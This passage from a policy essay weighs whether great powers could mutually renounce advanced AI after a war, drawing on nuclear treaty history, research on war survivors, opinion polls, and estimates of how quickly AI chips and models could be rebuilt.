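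India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT. India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union and the United States responded by joining other exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressured South Africa into calling off the test. South Africa still secretly built six bombs, but dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

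North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. It first gave notice in 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration, but suspended the notice one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of its notice and did not have to give any more. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council a month later. By 2011 North Korea had tested two bombs, and the other members had still issued no statement on the withdrawal. Its case shows how little the treaty can do about a government that is willing to be poor and isolated, especially when a powerful neighbour fears that government's collapse more than its bombs.

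Iraq cheated while it was a party to the treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. In other buildings on the same site, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared them.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war of 1991, the Security Council made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They found a large secret programme and destroyed what the bombing had missed. According to the US Air Force's later survey of the air war, planners had started with two nuclear targets, but inspectors eventually uncovered more than 20 sites.

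The discovery led the IAEA to strengthen its ordinary inspections. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, a country declares much more about its nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium. Most NPT members have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so the countries that most worry inspectors can refuse it.

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for a mutual renunciation of AI, because the treaty required the superpowers themselves to give up a whole class of weapon. It had no inspectors, and the secret Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it,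 and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Many of the people who ran the programme seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, largely because it saw little military use for them and already had nuclear weapons.

### Enforcing the rules by force

Some governments bomb nuclear sites when inspections fail or nobody trusts them. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor was under safeguards. The Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, unanimously condemned the attack.

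The raid removed one route to a bomb, since Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium. It also seems to have persuaded Saddam Hussein to put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors found ten years later. Historians disagree about how serious Iraq's intentions had been before the raid. Israel got a better result in 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Syria did not visibly rebuild it, and a civil war soon diverted its government's attention.

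The attacks on Iran are the largest test so far, and their consequences are not yet clear. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to operate.

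They also cancelled an inspection of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had just told the agency about. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June and have still not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in early July 2025. An Iranian academic, Mohammed Eslami, called this a softer form of withdrawal in TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what’s next for Iran*. In September 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had missed, Grossi said in an IAEA statement (2025). But Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November,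 the day the agency's board adopted another resolution on Iran, according to an IAEA report published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

The second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and schoolchildren in Minab. American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors saw only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting.

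Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where its most highly enriched uranium is. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it has not been able to check.

Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the American president keeps threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and wants a promise that the agency will keep what it learns confidential. Even an honest government in this position would hesitate to tell inspectors where its surviving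 equipment was, though Iran may well have things to hide. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in Iraq.

The strikes may still have delayed an Iranian bomb by years. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. The breach came before the bombing, so the war did not cause it, but the war made it far harder to measure. Strikes on data centres could also make a breach harder to measure, since they would wreck the buildings that satellites can see.

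Inspectors succeeded in Iraq after the 1991 war because Iraq had lost, was under crippling sanctions and had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and because the Security Council was united for a time. Iran is also under severe economic pressure, but it has not accepted defeat or agreed to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the Security Council is divided. A nuclear-armed great power that had fought to a draw would probably be even harder to inspect.

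In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 8 abstentions. Because Russia and China can veto any sanctions, the analyst Ali Vaez called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Even so, Iran has not left the NPT. Lawmakers have registered bills to withdraw, and the head of the parliament's security committee said on 23 November 2026 that parliament would pass one quickly once the country's leaders decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Earlier that month the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had called for Iran to consider leaving. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave, the Russian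 newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported. Russia is shielding Iran from punishment while urging it to stay in the treaty, which bars it from having nuclear weapons.

### The state of the treaties in late 2026

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The last draft declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States insisted on keeping that sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference.

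The conference's president had already weakened the draft in search of a compromise by removing criticism of North Korea, calls for a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, and a passage about keeping nuclear weapons under human control. If governments could not keep even a non-binding sentence about human control in 2026, they would need a considerable shock to accept a ban on AI.

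But the treaty remains in force when a conference fails. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members that they still had legal obligations and warned them to take three failures in a row very seriously. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that governments still support the treaty strongly in speeches but much less in their actions.

Agreements in which the great powers limit their own arsenals have fared worse. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped with the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed because Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Without inspections,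 each country had to rely largely on its own satellites and spies.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently did not answer before the deadline, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. He wanted a better treaty that would include China, which has a smaller arsenal and has refused to join. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the two largest arsenals now have no legal limits for the first time in over half a century. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

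Hostility alone does not explain the end of the numerical limits. They lasted nearly four years into a war in which American weapons were killing Russian soldiers, and they ended partly because Washington wanted a different deal. The United States and Russia still carry out several smaller Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk, and China chose to warn the United States before missile tests in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

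On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The promise is one sentence in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which sets no limits on the three countries' own weapons and no timetable for discussing any. After the meeting Trump said that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries have been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

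### Denying others and limiting oneself

The Shenzhen declaration fits a pattern throughout this history, in which great powers find it fairly easy to agree that other countries should not have a weapon, and much harder to limit their own. They give up little by denying it to others, keep their advantage and do not have to inspect each other. That is why the NPT could survive the Vietnam War, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and, so far, the wars in Ukraine and Iran. New START, by contrast, required each side to accept limits and inspections itself. The inspections ended first, followed by the limits.

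After a great-power war, an agreement to deny advanced AI to others would be more likely to survive than an agreement by the powers to give it up themselves. The United States and China could hate each other and still both want to keep the technology from terrorists and smaller countries. Each might enforce this on its own, through export controls and threats, without signing anything.

States can set aside even that shared interest when a dangerous country becomes useful to them. In the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A great power that had lost its own chip plants in a war might similarly help an ally build AI in return for access to it.

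The survivors might also be unable to deny AI to anyone. In 1968, the superpowers had most of the world's nuclear bombs and much of its nuclear technology. If a war wrecked the American and Chinese AI industries but spared those of several smaller countries, the two governments would be asking others to give up something they could no longer easily make themselves.

Great powers that denied advanced AI to others could still build it themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left its sponsors free to build nuclear weapons, and their combined stockpile peaked at more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

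## What studies of war survivors and opinion surveys show

A mutual ban on advanced AI would require much more trust between the great powers than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and it would probably need public support too. Studies of people who lived through past wars give some idea of how willing survivors might be to cooperate. Polls from the first years of the atomic bomb show what one country's public wanted to do about a frightening new weapon.

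### How war changes cooperation

The best-known review of this research, *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), has fairly hopeful findings. It pooled 16 studies, most of them about civil wars in countries such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal. Each study compared people who had experienced more violence with people who had experienced less. Some researchers asked them whether they joined local groups, went to community meetings, voted or trusted others. Others had them play games for real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to share a sum with an anonymous partner, who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the second player decides how much to send back.

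People who had experienced more violence were more cooperative on average, by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations on an index that combined all the measures. This effect is small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. It showed no sign of fading over the years after a war.

Most of the extra generosity went to people's own group. In the games, violence made people about 0.25 standard deviations more generous towards members of their own village, class or ethnic group, but 0.04 more generous towards outsiders, a difference that could easily be chance. In one experiment eight years after Sierra Leone's civil war, victims were less selfish towards people from their own village but not towards people from a distant one. Young footballers who had lived through heavier fighting gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and got more yellow and red cards.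 Violence did not make people more trusting.

Few of the outsiders in these experiments were former enemies. In Sierra Leone, for example, the villagers had not fought the distant village. A study in Tajikistan came closer to testing trust between enemies. Neighbours there had fought each other in the civil war, and researchers paired players with anonymous people from the same village. Players who had experienced more violence trusted their partners less, especially where the opposing groups lived side by side.

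Later research casts doubt on the hopeful findings and mostly confirms the findings of hostility. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, reanalysed 172 studies from more than 50 countries and found no effect of wartime violence on voting or general trust. Altruism rose slightly in the full set of studies, but not in those with the most reliable designs. People who had experienced violence joined more local groups, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

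The same people were more hostile to their former enemies and felt more threatened by them, by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. They also identified more strongly with their own side and were more likely to vote for its parties. These effects are no larger than the one Bauer and colleagues found for cooperation, but they held up much better under different methods and did not fade with time. Half of the studies measured attitudes between 4 and 22 years after the violence.

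However, Barceló found little sign that violence made people more authoritarian, more hawkish in general or less tolerant of groups that had played no part in the war. This only partly supports MacAskill's prediction that survivors would be less trusting. They might trust strangers about as much as before but distrust the enemy more. That would be very bad for a ban on AI, because the enemy's promise would matter most.

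Most of these studies are weakened by the fact that violence does not strike at random. Attackers may single out community leaders, for example, who were more active to begin with. Turkey allows a better test because its army assigns conscripts to bases by lottery, and for decades about a quarter of them went to the region where it was fighting Kurdish insurgents. In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler (2024) asked 1,283 veterans how much of 2,500 lira, slightly more than a month's minimum wage, they would donate to a poor family. Some were told that the family lived in an almost entirely Turkish province, and others that it lived in a mostly Kurdish one. They carried out the decisions of two randomly chosen participants with real money, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

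Men who had served in the conflict zone gave the Kurdish family 136 lira less than other veterans did, or about 8% of the average donation. They gave the Turkish family slightly more, though that difference could be chance. Both effects were stronger among men who had seen combat. The men made these donations 10 to 25 years after their service, and the family had done nothing to them. Kibris and colleagues suggest that the cooperation in earlier studies came mainly from hardship, because people in damaged communities need each other. The Turkish veterans had gone home to peaceful provinces where nobody needed them to cooperate.

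Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, used the same lottery and found little increase in social or political participation. Conscripts exposed to war were more hostile to minorities and more opposed to settling conflicts peacefully. That last result is less encouraging than Barceló's average across many countries, perhaps because soldiers react differently from civilians, who would make up most of the survivors of a war between great powers.

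### Why villages are a poor guide to governments

Sharing money with a neighbour in these games is very different from signing a treaty with an enemy. A player who trusts the wrong person loses a few days' wages, but a president who wrongly trusted a rival to give up superintelligence could lose the country. Presidents also have intelligence agencies to look for cheating, and they may have been sheltered from the war in a bunker.

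The studies also compare people who were more and less exposed to war within one society, so they would show no effect if a war made everybody in a country hate the enemy equally. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot measure what war does to a society as a whole, because there is no similar society without a war to compare it with. Civil wars in small, poor countries are also limited evidence about rivals on different continents that have nuclear weapons.

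Governments sometimes cooperate with a former enemy that their citizens still distrust. In a Fortune poll from November 1945, reprinted in *The Quarter's Polls* (1946), 63% of Americans expected Japan to wait for another chance to rule Asia, and only 20% thought it had learned its lesson. Less than six years later, the United States signed a security treaty with Japan. But American troops were occupying Japan, and both governments feared the Soviet Union. Two great powers that had fought to a draw would have neither reason to cooperate.

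### What Americans wanted to do about the atomic bomb

The polls of 1945 and 1946 are the nearest precedent for public opinion on renouncing a powerful technology just after a war. Their results seem contradictory because the answers depended heavily on what pollsters asked. The table gives three American poll results from October to December 1945, as reported in *The Quarter's Polls*.

| Question | More international answer | More national answer |
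|---|---|---|
| Who should control the secret of making atomic bombs? | The UN Security Council, 17% | The United States, 71% |
| What should the country rely on to defend itself? | A world organisation that prevents anyone from using the bomb, 48% | Its own ability to make better bombs, 43% |
| How could a world organisation best prevent the bomb's use? | A law against making bombs in any country, with detectives to enforce it, 54% | A world police force with bombs, while countries may build their own, 31% |

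Americans opposed handing the secret to the UN, but if the UN was going to act, they preferred that it ban the bomb everywhere, including in the United States. The question about a ban assumed that the UN would try, so it may overstate support. Canadians were similarly cautious. When a poll asked whether Britain, Canada and the United States should offer to join a world government with Russia and give it the secret, 58% preferred to keep the secret and 32% favoured the offer.

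Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, analysed 131 poll questions on international control of atomic weapons and found that Americans cared most about keeping the secret of the bomb. Most favoured negotiations and international inspection, and in early 1946 a majority supported international control even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. But whenever a question combined international control with sharing the secret, people rejected both. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way if voters believed that inspectors would pass the country's best models to the enemy.

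People had not thought much about these questions. Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews from the summer of 1946, when the US Navy was testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but half said they were not worried about it at all, and a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Most of those who opposed giving the UN the secret of the bomb had just said that other countries would soon have it anyway. Many said that worrying about the bomb was the government's job. These Americans had won the war, and no enemy had dropped an atomic bomb on their cities. Survivors of a war blamed on AI would probably worry much more, though they might be just as vague about treaties.

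American opinion hardened within about 18 months. In June 1946, 52% opposed giving the country's bombs to an international organisation before other countries had agreed to anything. By the end of the year, 68% opposed stopping production and destroying the bombs without an agreement. The share who thought the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, would cooperate with the United States fell from an average of 48% in the last three years of the war to 37% from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and to 22% from 1947 to 1949. This share is the closest polls come to measuring the trust that the worked game depends on, although it does not estimate how likely a rival is to refrain.

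By October 1947 fewer than 15% of Americans thought negotiations had a good chance of producing an agreement, but most still wanted them to continue. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, support for talks rose above 60%, and so did willingness to stop making bombs as part of an agreement. Eight months later, support for talks had fallen partway back. Still, the rise suggests that the public does not always respond to a rival's breakthrough by demanding a race. The government did choose to race, however, and President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

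Graham argues that public opinion and British pressure pushed a reluctant administration into negotiating over atomic energy. Public pressure did not make the government want an agreement, however. Officials who opposed international control understood the polls better than the scientists who supported it, and they framed the debate around the atomic secret and Soviet obstruction. Bernard Baruch told a colleague that the talks had to continue until the public came round to "the opinion we have".

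Americans were slower to turn against the bomb itself. Gallup (1998) found that 69% thought its development was a good thing in 1945 and 59% still thought so in 1949, but only 36% did in 1998. The share calling it a bad thing rose from 17% in 1945 to 56% in 1990, but Gallup gives no figures between 1949 and 1990, so the data do not show when opinion turned. Wording mattered here too. In another Gallup poll in 1945, 34% wished nobody had discovered the bomb, twice the share that called its development a bad thing.

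### How long fear of nuclear power lasted

Accidents at nuclear power stations turned some countries against nuclear power, even though they did not associate it with a wartime enemy. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but voters overwhelmingly rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident began. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in April 2023. By then most Germans told pollsters that they disagreed with the closure, so the policy had continued after the fear that led to it had faded.

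In Japan, opponents of restarting the reactors outnumbered supporters for more than a decade, but the government began restarting them in 2015. China stopped approving new nuclear plants after Fukushima and resumed the following year. The effect on policy lasted from about a year to several decades, and was longest where voters had a direct say or where the government had closed the plants permanently.

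Giving up reactors was also fairly safe. Italy and Germany could burn gas or import electricity, and having fewer nuclear power stations did not make them easier for a neighbour to conquer. Chernobyl had the most influence of any accident on weapons policy, because it helped persuade Ukraine's parliament to promise in 1990 that the country would have no nuclear weapons. Neither accident persuaded the great powers to give up theirs.

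### Polls on pausing or banning advanced AI

Even without a war, many people in Western countries want AI development to slow down. In September 2026 the firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France, according to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax. In each country, 45% to 51% agreed that AI was advanced enough and that developers should pause work on more powerful systems, while 31% to 40% wanted that work to continue because of its benefits. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

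An American poll that month found stronger support for a specific law. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and even among Republicans 63% were in favour. These voters may have been willing for the United States to act first, since an American law would not stop Chinese developers. But they may not have been thinking about China, and people often approve of a bill when a pollster describes it to them.

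Support for restraint looks weaker when pollsters mention rivals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, also from September. Most wanted to slow AI down but few wanted to stop it, and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. In the Politico poll, 44% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters supported a pause and 40% opposed it. Nearly half of these voters said that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

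An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC suggests that fear of AI is more widespread than fear of losing the race to build it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A war with China could easily reverse that order, because although it would make AI more frightening, it would also turn competition with China from an economic worry into a question of survival.

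In these polls, as in those from 1945, people favour control in general but become less sure when the question mentions a rival. Opinions given in peacetime can't tell us which concern would matter more to people after a war. None of the four polls covered China, and there seems to be no comparable public poll there on banning superintelligence. Chinese leaders do not have to win elections, but they would still have to govern a population that had lived through the war.

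A survey experiment could address the question more directly. Researchers could describe a war to randomly chosen groups, telling some that an AI had started it and others that the enemy had used AI to start it. They could then tell half of each group that the enemy was secretly rebuilding its advanced AI, and ask everyone whether their own country should do the same. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or a forecast of whether governments would ban advanced AI after a great-power war.

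## How quickly advanced AI could be rebuilt

Governments can choose to refrain only once they are able to rebuild advanced AI. How soon they can do so depends on how much computing power survives the war and how fast industry can replace the rest. It also depends on how quickly researchers learn to train AI with less computing power, which may matter most after a limited war.

### Where new chips come from

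American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but other companies make them. A chip plant prints each design onto silicon discs, called wafers, with a lithography machine that shines light through or off a patterned plate. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. After hundreds more steps, a packaging plant joins the processors to memory chips, many from South Korea. The finished chips need a data centre with cooling and a lot of electricity.

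Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's supply, according to CNBC figures that the Ukrainian site UA.News reported in December 2026. Nearly all of its most advanced chips, the 2-nanometre generation, still come from Taiwan. (Nanometre figures name generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Skilled people are as hard to replace as machines. Yadav and Reason, who studied how Taiwan might keep its plants out of Chinese hands, write that the lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them.

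A 2022 estimate put the cost of replacing Taiwan's chip industry in the trillions of dollars, and predicted that losing it would reduce world output to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. With enough money, new buildings could go up within a few years, but most of the engineers who knew how to get a high share of working chips from each wafer were in Taiwan. Samsung's and Intel's plants also relied on Taiwanese supplies.

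The plants TSMC has built abroad since then suggest a shorter delay, provided they survive. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, and it reached volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The plant uses a 4-nanometre process, closely related to the ones Nvidia used for the AI chips it sold from 2022 to 2025. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. A second Arizona plant should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start arriving at a third in September 2027. TSMC also plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News.

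If Taiwan's plants were destroyed tomorrow, the world could therefore still make fairly modern AI chips, though far fewer. Governments could give AI priority over phones and games consoles. The 15-year estimate may be about right for the whole chip industry, because cars, factories and household appliances need enormous numbers of chips, but it seems too long for the much smaller number a government would need to restart AI development.

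But TSMC needed more than four years to get its first Arizona plant into production in peacetime, with experienced staff from Taiwan, parts from all over the world and up to $6.6 billion in American grants. The company planned to spend as much as $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 alone (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). A country at the end of a great-power war would have less money and fewer skilled workers and parts. If missiles or saboteurs had also destroyed the Arizona plants or ASML's factories in the Netherlands, it would probably take more than ten years to make the most advanced chips again.

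A country could avoid the delay by using older chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older chips, such as those made by China's SMIC, costs up to 10 or 20 times as much as training it on the latest ones, and perhaps less. That cost would deter a company, but a frightened government might pay it.

### What would survive a limited war

At first, chips already installed would matter more than new ones. A war that hit the largest American and Chinese data centres would probably miss many smaller ones, as well as sites in countries that stayed out of the fighting. Missiles that destroy a data centre's power and cooling equipment may not destroy every chip, so engineers could salvage some. But repairs might take even longer than at Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf, because Amazon could draw on the rest of the world's industry.

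Surviving chips would wear out. Companies usually plan to replace AI chips after about five or six years, mostly because better ones appear, not because the old ones fail. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Spare parts would come from the broken ones. A country that looked after its old chips carefully could therefore keep using them for most of the time it took to build a new chip plant.

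The weights of existing models would be much harder to destroy, because the developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and nobody could find all the copies. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard the weights of their best models and keep them in relatively few places, so a war could conceivably destroy every copy of those. But the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best models that companies offered to the public. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

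The real gap is probably larger. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier. Open-weight models also do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret so that developers cannot train for them. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Even so, survivors left with only open-weight models might lose less than a year of progress.

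Running a saved model would require suitable hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model takes at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Smaller models fit on a single chip but are noticeably weaker. A university with one good server room could keep a useful model running through the worst of a limited war, but it could not serve a whole country or train a successor.

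Much of the knowledge would survive too. Researchers have published the basic methods for training large models in thousands of papers, and people who have used those methods live in dozens of countries. The details that companies keep secret are more likely to be lost, because perhaps only a few hundred people know them and many live near San Francisco, Beijing or London. But surviving models could help engineers work out what was lost. An engineer who had never trained a large model could ask one how to do it and have it write most of the code.

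### How much computing power survivors would need

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. This improvement, called algorithmic efficiency, comes from better model designs, better data and better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it happens. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then fitted a simple equation:

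ability = *k* × log(training operations) + *b*

Here log is the natural logarithm, *k* is how much a model gains from more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could reach the same ability with about a sixth of the computing needed the year before, because e^(0.297/0.168) is roughly 6.

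The estimate is very uncertain. The central estimates from three families of Meta's models were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement a year, and the full range was from no improvement to fiftyfold. The equation also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If some methods only work well at large scale, survivors with few chips would benefit less.

By the same equation, losing 99% of the computing power in a war would lower AI ability by roughly 0.168 × log(100), or about 0.77 points. A model trained with GPT-5's methods and 1% of its computing power would score about 1.88. That is between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are roughly a year older than GPT-5.

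If 1% of the world's AI chips survived a war and nobody made any more, developers could train the models they had before the war once their methods were 100 times as efficient. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, that would take log(100)/log(6), or about 2.6 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 6.6 years. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

| Chips that survive | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | Twofold a year | 30% a year |
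|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 10.0 | 26.3 |

The wait depends more on the pace of research than on how many chips are destroyed. Destroying 99.9% of the chips instead of 99% adds little more than a year at the fastest rate of improvement, while slowing that rate from sixfold to twofold a year adds four years even with 1% of the chips surviving. At the twofold rate, the wait with 1% surviving is 6.6 years, which would become 7.8 if a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year. If new production doubled the stock every year, the wait would fall to 3.3 years.

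These sums may overstate the delay, because the best models took less computing than outsiders had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them would finish 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A company that owned a million such chips would still have 10,000 after losing 99% of them.

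That calculation is only a rough guide. The chips would all need power and would have to be in one place or have very fast connections. A developer also runs many experiments before the final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, survivors who did not know its methods would need more computing to match it.

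However, survivors might not have to start from scratch. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then practises tasks and improves by trial and error (reinforcement learning). According to ITHome's report on Kaplan's figures, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of ability rose from 130 to 140. Most of that gain must have come after pretraining. A country that had the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could skip pretraining and use its few chips for reinforcement learning.

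These calculations estimate only how soon survivors could get back to where AI was when the war began. They don't estimate when anyone could build superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computing that would take, and a war might start before or after someone had found out.

### Why the war would slow research

The estimate of sixfold a year is for a rich, well-connected industry at peace. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and after the war they would have far fewer chips to run them on. Some researchers would be dead, and armies would have conscripted others or put them to work on radar and air defence. Governments would stop publication and travel, so each country would have to discover for itself what its enemies already knew.

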